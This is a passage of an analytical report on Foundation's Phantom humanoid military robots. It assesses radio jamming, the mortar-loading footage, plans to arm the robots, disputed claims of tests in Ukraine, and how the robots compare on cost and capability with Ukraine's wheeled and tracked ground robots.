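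Foundation's plan to test weapons in 2027 doesn't contradict him, because a test isn't a deployment. But its hope of having Phantoms on American front lines within 18 months does contradict him, unless the robots only carry things. Pathak was more cautious in early 2025, when he told Asplund that collecting the data for a general robot model would probably take a decade.

### The jammed link

Teleoperation avoids many of these problems, because a person can recognise a strange door or a man under a cardboard box. But it needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

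A radio link to the Phantom is weakest where the robot is most useful, near the enemy and far from its own side. In open ground, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the Phantom is two kilometres from its operator and 200 metres from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jamming signal reaches it a hundred times stronger than the commands. Radios that hop between frequencies or aim their signal in a narrow beam can make up some of the difference. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed from a distance, but it can snag or break when the robot drags it round corners and through doors.

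Jamming can cause trouble without cutting the link completely. If it delays the video by half a second, a Phantom walking at full speed will have moved 85 cm by the time the operator sees where it was.

Autonomy removes the need for the link if the computer is on the robot. Xue and colleagues' door-opening network ran its vision on a separate computer, as Calvert and colleagues point out, so cutting the connection would have stopped that robot even though no person was steering it. Calvert's team put everything on board. If the link fails, their robot can finish the current task or make a controlled stop, whichever its programmer chose beforehand.

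This works well for a supply run. The operator picks the destination while the link is good, and if it drops, the robot walks the last stretch alone or turns back. But without the operator, nobody can step in when the software misjudges a ditch, and Pathak's design depends on those interventions.

It is harder to decide what a robot should do when it loses contact with its operator if the robot is armed. If it holds its fire, an enemy can stop it from shooting by jamming the signal, but if it keeps firing, no one is approving each shot.

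## The mortar video and the plan to add weapons

In May 2026 Foundation released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar, a job soldiers usually do by hand while standing beside the tube. Duncan says the robot "moves gingerly", but doesn't mention how many rounds it loaded, how long it took, who stood nearby or whether the mortar fired. The lead picture of ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) probably comes from the same footage. The picture's file name identifies the robot as an MK-1, the model with weak hands and no proper wrists.

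Foundation later tried the same task in front of a visitor. In July an MK-1 failed to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). A trained soldier needs a few seconds per round. A single failure could have a minor cause, such as a loose cable, but the visit is still better evidence than the film of how the robot usually performs, because Foundation couldn't choose which attempt the visitor saw.

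Loading a mortar means picking up a round, raising it over the mouth of the tube, lining it up and letting go. The MK-1 is strong enough to do this. A medium mortar round weighs about 4 kg, and holding it 60 cm from the shoulder takes about 24 newton-metres, a fifth of the torque Foundation lists for that joint. Lining it up is harder, because the round fits the tube closely and has to go in at the tube's angle. Without proper wrists, the MK-1 has to make many of the final adjustments with its elbow and shoulder, which also shift the round sideways. If the forearm is 30 cm long, tilting the round five degrees from the elbow moves it about 2.6 cm, which the robot then has to correct. This may be why the robot was so slow in May, and perhaps why it failed in July.

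### The Nevada footage

In June, a report circulated of live-fire footage from a range in Nevada. It probably described the mortar footage or more footage from the same day. Most infantry mortars fire as soon as the round reaches the bottom of the tube, so footage of a robot loading a live round also shows live fire.

A separate film of a Phantom shooting a gun is less likely. On 17 July Pathak told WIRED that "we have some kinetic things we're exploring" and that Foundation would probably unveil something "in the next couple of months". He would have had little reason to say this if the company had released such a film a month earlier. Duncan's article mentions only the May footage. This is an inference from what people didn't say, and Foundation could settle the matter by giving the date, the place and the type of round.

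### What one film can establish

If the footage is a single take, it shows that an MK-1 can grip a mortar round, stay upright while moving it, and complete the whole sequence at least once. That is a real achievement for a machine that the BBC's reporter saw pushing children's blocks a few weeks later.

The video doesn't show what was controlling the robot. Orrall steered an MK-1 with a headset in 2025, and a robot under that kind of control can look just like one running on its own software. If a person was steering the robot in May, the video is evidence about its hands and balance but not about Cortex.

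The number of attempts matters just as much, because even a very unreliable robot can produce a clean video. If the robot fails nine times out of ten, the chance of at least one success in n takes is 1 − 0.9^n, which reaches 90% at 22 takes. A crew could film that many in a day. An uncut film of ten successful loads in a row would be far more persuasive, though at the 95% confidence level it would still be consistent with a robot that fails about one time in four.

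Loading a mortar also doesn't involve aiming it. Soldiers aim a mortar by setting the direction and angle of the tube, often using coordinates from an observer elsewhere, and the person who drops in the round may never see the target. A Phantom that can load a mortar might therefore still be unable to aim a rifle.

The video also does not show the robot working under the pressure of combat. Mortar crews often move soon after firing because radar and drones can find them. A loader that needs 15 minutes would keep the mortar and any soldiers helping it in one place for too long.

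Scott Patterson, who spent 11 years in the Marines and now runs a laundry robotics startup, watched the video and wondered why anyone would use a humanoid for the job. "You just make an auto turret," he told Focal News. Some armies already have vehicle-mounted mortars with mechanical loaders. Pathak generally answers such objections by saying that a humanoid can use existing tools and weapons without anyone redesigning them. A robot that could load an ordinary mortar and then carry away the empty crates would have that advantage over a turret, but it would have to load about as fast as a soldier. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at UC Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology trails the market's expectations by "a decade or even more".

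### From ammunition to targets

News reports often run together four different abilities: handling ammunition, carrying a weapon, firing on a person's command, and choosing targets.

Handling ammunition covers moving, inspecting and loading it, while a soldier decides whether and when to shoot. The mortar is hard to classify because letting go of a live round fires the weapon. A person has still picked the target and given the order, but the robot sets off the shot, and fumbling the round changes when the mortar fires. With a dummy round, the robot is only handling ammunition.

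A robot can carry a weapon as cargo or hold it ready for use. For cargo, Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* described robots that can "inspect and transport weapons", and NextGen Defense reported a capacity of more than 20 kg of "payload or weapons". Delivering a boxed rifle is the same work as delivering water. The MK-1 appeared to hold a weapon ready for use when Campbell visited Foundation's headquarters. Seven months later, Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, thought the MK-1 was unlikely in the near future to handle a gun or to charge into gunfire unaided. The two accounts are compatible because gripping a pistol for a visitor is much easier than carrying one through a building.

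An armed robot has to keep its weapon aimed where the operator wants, fire only on command, and recover its aim afterwards. The kick of a single rifle shot is probably no worse than the shoves the MK-1 withstood for the BBC, but it twists the hand, the robot's weakest part. The BBC report carried by Hiru News leaves open whether Foundation can build hands that can operate a weapon made for people. In that report, Griffin said the company was setting its engineers extremely hard challenges. Foundation could avoid the problem by bolting a gun to the arm and firing it electrically. That would be easier to build, but it would undercut part of Pathak's argument that a humanoid can pick up whatever a soldier uses.

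A robot that chooses targets has to tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a fighter who is surrendering, and then act on that judgement. In practice there is no sharp line between this and firing on command. "Autonomy is a spectrum," Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic told TIME (2026). Pathak's favourite example falls in the middle. According to Tangermann, he told The Wall Street Journal that instead of bombing a building, an army could send in humanoids to "go directly to the target". A commander would have named the target in advance, but if the robot has to recognise that person in a dark room, the software makes the decision most likely to go wrong.

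Lining up a mortar round takes more dexterity than pulling a trigger, so Foundation might get a Phantom to shoot before it can load a mortar reliably. A robot can load a mortar autonomously or fire a rifle under complete remote control, so progress with the mortar is weak evidence of how close the company is to a robot that picks its own targets.

Pathak also gave Koetsier an argument for arming the robot that doesn't depend on autonomy, in *Terminator?*, an interview recorded at Thanksgiving 2025. If the first robot through the door is harmless, he said, enemies won't expose themselves, so it has to be "first body and deadly". This is only partly convincing. Defenders who ignore an unarmed robot let its cameras map the room and find them, and if they shoot it, they give away their position. An unarmed Phantom would therefore be useful for entering buildings, though soldiers would still have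 to deal with whoever it found.

The company's main public claims and demonstrations fall on the scale as follows.

| Date | Claim or demonstration | Ability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | People operate the robot and decide whether to fire (Electronics360) | Firing on command | Intention |
| November 2025 | The first robot in must be "deadly" (Koetsier) | Firing; Pathak's line leaves open who decides | Argument |
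| February 2026 | An MK-1 holds four guns at headquarters (Campbell) | Carrying a weapon | Demonstration before a reporter |
| April 2026 | Robots can inspect and transport weapons (Semafor) | Carrying a weapon, as cargo | Reported ability |
| May 2026 | A Phantom loads a mortar (Duncan) | Handling ammunition; firing too, if the round was live | Company film; failed before a visitor in July |
| June 2026 | The US pilot covers handling weapons but not firing them (Hiru News) | Handling ammunition, carrying a weapon | Pathak's description |
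| June 2026 | Weaponisation is part of the testing in Ukraine (Hiru News) | Unclear | Pathak's statement |
| July 2026 | Tests of weaponisation options could start in 2027 (Politis) | Probably firing on command | Plan |
| Summer 2026 | People could be less involved when a robot has under a minute to act (Duncan) | Possibly choosing targets | Hope for the future |

Foundation has not clearly demonstrated anything in public beyond carrying a weapon, unless the mortar round was live. News coverage has often claimed more. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) said Foundation was trying out "its armed Phantom units with the US military", although Pathak had just told the BBC that the American pilot project excluded firing. In Hungary, Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) overstated the July plan, saying the robots could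 use weapons from 2027 and had already been tested in Ukraine. ntv put its picture of the mortar under the heading "Test with Ukrainian military", which could lead readers to mistake a company demonstration for an army trial.

### The limits of the American pilot

Pathak's June remark is the clearest public description of what the US military was letting the Phantom do with weapons. "Handling" could cover inspecting a rifle, carrying ammunition or loading a mortar with dummy rounds. Loading a live mortar round would seem to break the rule, unless the military counts the soldier who gives the order as the one who fires. Pathak didn't say where the limit is, and the description is his rather than the Pentagon's.

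eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reports that in February Foundation was already in talks with officials tied to President Trump about a wider military role that might later include arming the robots. Four months later, the pilot still excluded firing. The talks may have led to something outside the pilot, but Pathak didn't mention anything like that to the BBC.

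The pilot could still produce useful results without live fire. If a robot drops one magazine in 50, for example, it isn't ready to hold a loaded gun. But handling trials can't show how well the robot aims, what recoil does to its joints, or what happens when the video lags as the operator gives the order to fire. Weapons tests in 2027 would begin with almost no data on those questions, and in the United States they would require either a change to the pilot or a separate agreement.

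Pathak said weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine. But Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology organisation, says no demonstrations took place, according to Focal News, so his remark is weak evidence of any weapons work.

### The timetable

In 2025 Pathak talked about armed robots without giving a date. That October he described the Phantom as a "first line of defense" that would reduce casualties in ground warfare, according to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*. In early November he told Newsweek that the general principle was for the robots to do anything humans do, and "that's step one". Later that month Foundation listed the robot's jobs as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, neither of which requires a gun.

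Foundation began giving dates in 2026, initially for deploying the robots rather than arming them. In April, Pathak told Semafor, "We want to be able to validate this year and scale next year," referring to robots that would survey enemy territory and move to front lines away from civilians. At the end of May, The Next Web reported that the company aimed to reach the front with the US military in 12 to 18 months, or between late May and late November 2027.

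That goal fits badly with the July plan. Even if weapons tests began on January 1, 2027, Foundation would have less than 11 months to finish them, satisfy the military and train operators before the deployment window closed. The two dates make sense together only if the first Phantoms at the front are unarmed. The 2027 start for weapons tests is more plausible on its own, because the MK-2 is due to enter early production at the start of that year and Pathak expects its wrists to help with firing.

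The other July promise, from WIRED's interview, had a shorter deadline of "the next couple of months", which ended in mid-September. InternetUA's account of the MK-2, which Foundation presented on 18 November, mentions no weapon. Foundation may have developed the "kinetic things" without showing them, but the MK-2 was built to carry loads in bad weather.

By November the company was also describing its plans more cautiously. InternetUA reported that it didn't rule out armed versions if the US military asked for them, but that its defence work was concentrated on logistics. In July Pathak had talked as though Foundation would decide when to start testing weapons. The November wording leaves it to the military to ask, and the military's pilot didn't allow the robot to fire when Pathak last described it.

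## The tests in Ukraine

Foundation says it sent two Phantom MK-1s to Ukraine in February 2026 and tested them there, but there is good reason to doubt this. Craig Smith, a journalist who travelled with the team, said they never crossed the border, and Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology organisation, confirmed that no demonstrations took place, according to Focal News. The robots may have reached Ukraine at some other time, but the accounts of a test there come from Foundation's executives.

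Foundation says the robots collected supplies in dangerous areas. The US government backed the tests and Ukrainian officials took part, according to The Next Web, citing a CNBC report from late May. Foundation hasn't made public where the robots worked, which Ukrainian unit hosted them, how long they stayed, how many runs they attempted or completed, or whether a person was steering them. The reports don't describe any particular run.

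Any test in February was probably brief and held indoors or on a dry day. Much of Ukraine is under snow or mud that month, and the MK-1 has no protection against water.

### From scouting to supply runs

The first reports, in March, were about scouting. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), The Independent (Uganda)'s reprint of Campbell's TIME article, says that two Phantoms went to Ukraine "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support". That was the stated purpose of the trip, and the robots may have done something different once they arrived. The article also says that Foundation wants to get Phantoms onto the front line, where it could improve them through real use, so presumably they had not been there yet.

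Other outlets soon left out that distinction. On 13 March Levytska, citing TIME, wrote that Foundation had "handed over" the robots to Ukraine, which suggests that Ukrainians were now in charge of them. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, recorded "frontline testing in combat and reconnaissance roles". On 17 March, eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) said the trip would help engineers learn how the technology performs under real combat conditions.

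By the end of May, reports described the robots' job as logistics. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) described them moving supplies, though the same writer had reported in March that they were limited to reconnaissance. The OECD database changed in the same way. Its new entry, OECD's *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026), lists logistics tasks as the robots' current work and combat as a future use.

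These versions don't necessarily conflict. A robot that carries a crate to a dugout can also film the route, and Focal News says the company described the February trip as covering both supply runs and reconnaissance. The June version is harder to reconcile with the others, because an army trial still running in June is very different from a demonstration in February, which might last an afternoon. Ratopati's *Foundation Robotics Develops 'Phantom' Humanoid Robot for Military and Civilian Use*, which retells the BBC's report, says the Ukrainian army was testing two units at the time and that the testing included weaponisation. Humanoid.Guide more carefully attributes the claim about the Ukrainian military to Foundation.

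| Published in 2026 | Account | What the robots did | Where, or with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | The Independent (Uganda), from TIME | Went to support reconnaissance | Ukraine; the front line was the aim |
| March | eWeek | Reconnaissance only | "Battlefield testing" |
| May | The Next Web, from CNBC | Supply pickups | Hazardous areas, with Ukrainian officials |
| June | Ratopati, from the BBC | Tests that included weaponisation | The Ukrainian army |
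| November | Focal News | No demonstrations | The team never crossed the border |

The reported results also improved as outlets retold them. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, relaying the CNBC report, cites Pathak as saying that the tests proved the robot's "potential to perform supply pickups". The Next Web left out "potential" and wrote that the tests proved the robots can do the job. eWeek added that they could do it successfully in hazardous conditions. Vasylchuk, in *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*, added evacuation to the tasks. A robot could show "potential" by lifting a single box outside a combat zone. Evacuating a wounded soldier would be far beyond the MK-1, which carries 20 kg.

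Retellings also moved the tests closer to the front. Ukrinform quoted CNBC as describing "a pilot demonstration", but RBC-Ukraine's *Humanoid combat robots enter battlefield trials in Ukraine* (2026) cited the same CNBC report for trials "directly on the front lines". In July, Stenlund's *Humanoida krigsrobotar testas i Ukraina* (2026) told Swedish readers that humanoids could be on the battlefield "on a larger scale" the next year, implying that a smaller number were already there.

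TIME, CNBC and the BBC all got their accounts of the trial from LeBlanc or Pathak, so the number of articles adds almost no evidence beyond the two executives' own statements.

### Craig Smith and the border

Focal News published its article on 14 November. It reports Smith's account and Brave1's confirmation, and quotes an email in which LeBlanc wrote that he "didn't mean to suggest we'd actually delivered a demo". The federal records it mentions concern Foundation's American contracts and have no bearing on whether the robots reached Ukraine.

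The article has weaknesses. Its byline is "staff", it paraphrases Smith, and it quotes only a few words of the email. It also leaves unclear whether "they" means the people, the robots or both. If only the robots stopped at the border, LeBlanc could have gone on without them, which would explain how he could tell TIME what he had seen in Ukraine.

Even so, LeBlanc's email is hard to dismiss. In TIME's account, he described what he discovered "upon taking Phantom to Ukraine", and he was still a Foundation executive when the Focal News article appeared, so he had good reason to defend the story. Instead he backed away from it, conceding only that there was no demonstration, which leaves open whether the robots arrived. LeBlanc is now suing the company, so anything new he says about the trip will warrant more caution.

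Brave1's answer matters because Brave1 connects developers with the Ukrainian military and, since 2025, has run a scheme for foreign companies that want to test their equipment in Ukraine. According to eWeek's March article, hundreds of ground robot designs have gone through its programme. If Ukrainian officials helped to test the Phantom, as CNBC reported, Brave1 would probably have known.

The tests could still have taken place in secret. Ukrainian units often keep trials quiet because Russia would attack the site if it could find it. A brigade can also try out a machine without telling Brave1, and the robots could have crossed the border after Smith went home. Ukraine's defence ministry declined to comment on the project and the Pentagon didn't respond, according to Vasylchuk, which is consistent with either a secret trial or no trial at all. The Pentagon sent TIME a statement about humanoids,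 but it was about developing prototypes in general.

The need for secrecy is a better reason to hide the location of the tests than to withhold all evidence of them, since Foundation itself publicised them. The company could release a customs document, a dated video with the background blurred, or a statement from a Ukrainian officer who doesn't give a surname. Any of these would help support its account without revealing the location to Russia.

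The Phantom probably did no testing in Ukraine in February. It may have done some later in the spring, but the evidence for that is Pathak's word. This weakens the common description of the unarmed Phantom as field-tested. If Smith is right, the February trip didn't take it beyond the demonstration stage, and the 2027 weapons tests would build on much less experience than Foundation has implied.

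Other outlets have been slow to report the dispute. Three days after the Focal News article, Wilkins still wrote that two Phantoms had gone to the front lines and "reportedly performed reconnaissance duties".

### The first humanoids in a combat theatre

Foundation calls the trip the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre. A theatre is the whole region in which a war takes place, which here includes all of Ukraine. Moving boxes in a warehouse in Lviv, about 70 km from the Polish border and roughly 1,000 km from the fighting in Donetsk, would therefore count. If the robots never entered Ukraine, the claim is false.

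Everhem's *Why Send Humans When You Can Build Droids* turned the claim into "active frontline evaluation". The front would have been a strange place to test such an unready machine. TIME points out that captured drones already give away sensitive data, and a Phantom that fell over near Russian positions would have given the Russians its computer and software. A sensible first trial would take place well behind the lines.

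LeBlanc may well have learned something from the trip, whatever happened to the robots. He told TIME that Ukraine was "a complete robot war", with machines doing most of the fighting and people supporting them, the reverse of his time in Afghanistan. Soldiers stay in fortified positions and are most exposed to drones when they leave. He concluded that humanoids could bring soldiers supplies and scout places that drones can't get into, such as low bunkers. These are sensible ideas about what an army might want, but he could have got them by talking to soldiers, without testing the robots.

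Another argument in the TIME article is that a robot with a heat signature like a person's could confuse enemy surveillance. That would be useful for a decoy, which could draw drones away from soldiers, though a heated dummy costs much less than a humanoid. It is a drawback for a supply robot, because Russian drone pilots hunt for people on foot. A Phantom carrying food and ammunition would look like a person on a thermal camera and attract the attack it was supposed to avoid. It might also lead the drone to the dugout.

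### What Foundation learned, and when

Reports link three faults to the Ukrainian tests: a small payload, no waterproofing and too little battery life for long use. Foundation set out to fix all three with the MK-2. The dates don't fit well with the account given by The Next Web and others, in which the tests revealed the faults and Foundation then worked to fix them.

TIME's reporter visited San Francisco in late February and saw a Phantom collapse more than once. The article already lists the main improvements planned for the MK-2, then due in April: waterproofing, bigger battery packs, a load of 175 pounds (79 kg) and simpler electronics less likely to short-circuit. Foundation almost certainly knew about these faults before it sent robots to Ukraine in February, because it could hardly have discovered them there and expected to launch a redesigned machine in April. Most of them, such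 as the lack of waterproofing, were obvious without a battlefield test.

The MK-2 then slipped from April to November, which gave Foundation another seven months to use anything it had learned. The swappable joint module is the feature most likely to have come from the field tests. It isn't on TIME's list, though the list may be incomplete, and it is the kind of feature a soldier would ask for after seeing a robot break far from a workshop. But engineers could also have thought of it after months of repairing MK-1s in San Francisco.

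The payload target kept changing in the meantime. In May Pathak told CNBC that the new robot would carry twice as much as the old one, or about 40 kg. That was half of what TIME had reported in March and less than half of what Foundation had announced in November. If field results had driven the design, the target would more likely have settled on the load Ukrainian soldiers needed the robot to carry.

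Pathak had a sound reason for going to Ukraine. As with drones and machine guns, he told TIME, "you first have to get them into the hands of customers." Ukrainian drone makers work this way. When a unit reports that its radios fail on a certain frequency, the factory changes the part, and the unit may have a new version within weeks. Foundation presented its next model, the MK-2, nine months after the February trip, and that model doesn't seem to have gone to any Ukrainian unit. In May the company had planned to send improved robots to Ukraine before the end of the year, but when it presented the MK-2, only six weeks of the year remained and it was struggling to pay its staff.

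### Ukraine's own humanoid programme

Ukraine has shown interest in humanoids, whether or not it ever tested a Phantom. In July 2026 Brave1 announced grants for companies developing humanoid robots for the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Everhem. The robots are meant to replace soldiers on the "zero line", the forward edge of Ukrainian positions, where the danger is greatest. The grants also make Brave1's answer about the Phantom more credible, because an organisation willing to pay for humanoids would have little reason to deny seeing one.

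A grant pays for development and doesn't commit the army to buying the result. How much the programme can achieve depends on the size of the grants and on what a robot must do to win one. A grant of $50,000 might pay for the motors and computers in one prototype. Foundation raised $11 million in its first round, and two years later its robot still lacked proper wrists. If a robot only has to walk across a room and lift a box to win a grant, a developer could start with a commercial Chinese humanoid and add software, but a robot that had to carry ammunition through mud would need a new body.

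Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expected simpler wheeled machines to remain preferable to humanoids for now because of cost and the limits of the technology. Wheeled robots already carry supplies to Ukrainian positions, so a humanoid has to do something they can't, such as climb down a ladder into a bunker or open a door.

The most ambitious plan came from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister who was in office when Foundation says its robots arrived. He had earlier founded the Army of Drones, a programme to supply Ukraine's forces with uncrewed aircraft. On 26 September 2026 he launched an "Army of Robots" at a technology conference in Lviv and called for a "new Manhattan Project", according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. He set a deadline of six months for getting humanoid-like robots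 into battle, and of one year for carrying out an assault with no infantry.

Fedorov illustrated his point with an AI-generated video of humanoids and crab-like robots crossing a barren front line. Livingstone adds that the work in the video is still too complicated for the robots Ukraine has in service. This fits poorly with Foundation's story. If a humanoid had carried supplies at the front while Fedorov ran the defence ministry, he would have had real footage to show, or at least a success to mention, and his six-month goal would have been partly met before he set it. He may have had reasons to leave the Phantom out, such as secrecy or a preference for Ukrainian companies, so this is only weak evidence against Foundation's account of the February test.

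Six months is very little time. Foundation has been working for two years and has built a second model, but it does not expect to begin testing weapons until 2027. A Ukrainian team starting in September would have to buy an existing humanoid or settle for something simpler. Fedorov also no longer controls the ministry's budget, so he needs private money or his successor's support.

His target may be easier to meet than it sounds, depending on its wording. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) describes the target as a humanoid robot in combat, while Livingstone's version is humanoid-like robots on the battlefield. A tracked robot with two arms that unloads crates behind the front could meet Livingstone's version by March.

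## Humanoids compared with drones and wheeled ground robots

Foundation gave the Phantom two legs and two hands mainly because doors, stairs, truck cabs, tools and rifles are made to fit the human body. But Ukraine's forces already run tens of thousands of robot missions a month, mostly with machines on wheels or tracks, so an army considering the Phantom has to compare it with those machines as well as with a soldier on foot.

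### Fallujah and the case for legs

The human shape has the most to offer inside buildings. The unnamed roboticist who told WIRED that soldiers still die going through doors gave Fallujah as the example. Several thousand insurgents hid in 10,000 buildings there, and American troops went from door to door. (The roboticist placed the battle in the first Gulf War, but the house-to-house fighting took place in 2004, during the Iraq War.)

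If 3,000 insurgents hid in groups of three, they would have occupied 1,000 buildings and left 9,000 empty, but soldiers had to enter all 10,000 as if somebody were waiting inside. If robots had gone in first, and the insurgents had destroyed one in each occupied building, the army would have lost 1,000 robots. At about $100,000 each, the price Politis reports for a Phantom, that comes to $100 million, roughly the price of one modern fighter jet. Many governments would pay that to keep their soldiers out of 1,000 ambushes.

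Pathak told Euronews that humanoids would fill a gap alongside drones as ground combat becomes more dangerous for soldiers. Drones do leave a gap. According to CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth*, Russian soldiers in basements, dugouts or ruined buildings are hard to find or kill from the air, and clearing them out usually means sending infantry. A small drone can fly in through a broken window but can't get through a closed door.

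The ability to use trucks, tools and guns is a weaker reason to build a humanoid, because an army owns this equipment and can adapt it in advance. Fitting a truck with motors that turn the wheel and press the pedals is much easier than building a robot to sit in the cab. The human shape is most useful around things the army doesn't own and can't adapt beforehand, such as the stairs in a house its soldiers have never entered.

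Hands could also help at either end of a supply run. A wheeled robot can bring crates to a dugout, but somebody has to come out to unload them or to lift a badly wounded soldier aboard. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists loading and unloading among the routine tasks to automate soon. A humanoid could ride along and do this work, though arms bolted to the vehicle might do it too.

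### Price, falls and an unsteady gun

A Phantom costs far more than the machines it would compete with. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts the price at about $150,000, while Politis puts it at about $100,000. By mid-2026 Ukraine's forces had received 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million through one procurement marketplace, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*. At about $11,400 each, nine to 13 of those robots cost as much as one Phantom. Foundation hopes to cut the Phantom's price below $20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Open Magazine. That would close most of the gap, but the target assumes a factory producing 40,000 robots a year.

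Height is another drawback. A one-metre wall can hide a low cart completely, but it hides a standing Phantom only to the waist. The robot could crouch, but its knee motors would have to work harder while it stayed down. Noise is probably a smaller drawback. Footsteps and whining motors would give a Phantom away on a wooden staircase, but tracks and propellers are also loud.

The Phantom's complexity makes it harder to keep running. Militarnyi counts about 20 motors in the MK-1 and notes that each has to work reliably. If every motor has a 99% chance of lasting a month at the front, the chance that all 20 will last is 82%, compared with 96% for a cart with four motors. With the 29 joints that Foundation lists, the chance falls to 75%. A cart can often drive back on three motors, but a humanoid with a failed knee falls over, and the MK-1 can't get up.

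A purpose-built mount also holds a gun more steadily than a hand does. The mount needs only two joints, one to turn the gun sideways and one to tilt it, while an arm that moves like a human's has seven. If each joint is off by a random 0.05 degrees, the errors combine to about 0.07 degrees for the mount and 0.13 degrees for the arm. At 100 metres, the mount's shots typically land 12 cm from the aiming point, close enough to hit a man's chest, while the arm's land 23 cm away and often miss it. Recoil and swaying legs would add to the arm's error, though a second hand on the rifle would help. Across a five-metre room, the same joint errors move the shot by only about a centimetre or less, so unsteadiness matters much less for a robot searching a house than for one guarding a field.

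A vehicle can carry heavier weapons too. The Termit, a tracked robot made by the Ukrainian company Tencore, can carry an automatic grenade launcher or a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun, according to *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Browning weighs about 38 kg, nearly twice what most accounts say the MK-1 can carry.

### Ukraine's record with ground robots

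Ukraine's forces used ground robots in roughly 2,900 operations in November 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Surge Is Real* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) reports 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The total reached a record 31,398 in October, or one mission every 85 seconds, according to Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Farrell attributes the growth to Russia's small attack drones, which have made the land near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles.

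These official figures count only successful missions. Units log each completed mission on Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on equipment. That gives them a reason to record every short run, so part of the increase may come from more thorough reporting. Most of it is probably real, because the army has been buying many more robots. By late August it had contracted for more than 22,000 in 2026, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

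Some units now depend on ground robots. Bidochko reports that robots handle up to 90% of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026, and the brigade says robots carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Another brigade says robots handle 70% of its front-line logistics, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

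Small Wars Journal gives a figure of roughly 80% for the front as a whole. That may be too high. The best-known brigades are also the keenest users of robots, and Bidochko notes that heavy aerial drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

Few of the ground robots fight. Combat accounts for 2% of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, and Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 vehicles, told Rozouvan that "a very small number" have combat roles. But armed ground robots have done things that no humanoid has. In late 2025, one with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, with a break every 48 hours for maintenance and reloading, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. In February 2026, ground robots and drones cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk without a Ukrainian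 soldier entering the battlefield, according to CEPA. In July, an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets.

The largest reported robot assault failed. In early November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were packed with explosives. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones stopped them. Legs would not have solved that problem, because a Phantom would have faced the same drones while being taller and probably slower.

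Losses are heavy even on supply runs. Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, according to Bidochko. At $11,400 per robot, those losses cost $23,000 to $57,000 a day, and losing the same number of Phantoms at $100,000 each would cost $200,000 to $500,000.

In one rescue, six robots failed to reach a soldier trapped near Russian positions. The seventh travelled 64 km and brought him back alive after 33 days. At the marketplace's average price, the six lost robots would have cost about $68,000 in total, less than one Phantom.

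Russia also loses many ground robots, though Ukraine's figures conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213. The longer period should have the larger total. The 4,000 figure may include robots that were damaged and repaired, or count the same robot twice if it was hit twice.

### Supplies, a house and a trench

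The table compares the Phantom with the ground robots Ukraine uses now. The Phantom's load and endurance figures are those Foundation advertises for the MK-2, and the speed figure is for the MK-1.

| | Phantom | Ukrainian ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 91 kg | 200–300 kg on front-line missions |
| Top speed | About 6 km/h | Up to 15 km/h (Bidochko) |
| Endurance | Four to six hours, less when loaded | One Termit averaged 4.9 hours on the move per sortie (Lowy Institute) |
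| Price | $100,000 (Politis) to $150,000 (Militarnyi) | $11,400 on average (Euromaidan Press); from one maker $30,000, or $50,000 with a heavy machine gun (CEPA) |

*Machines instead of people* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives the load figure for ground robots. A wheeled robot can carry 200 kg of water and ammunition to a position 2 km away in one trip. The MK-2 would need three trips and two hours of walking at top speed. The MK-1, carrying 20 kg at a time, would need ten trips and almost seven hours.

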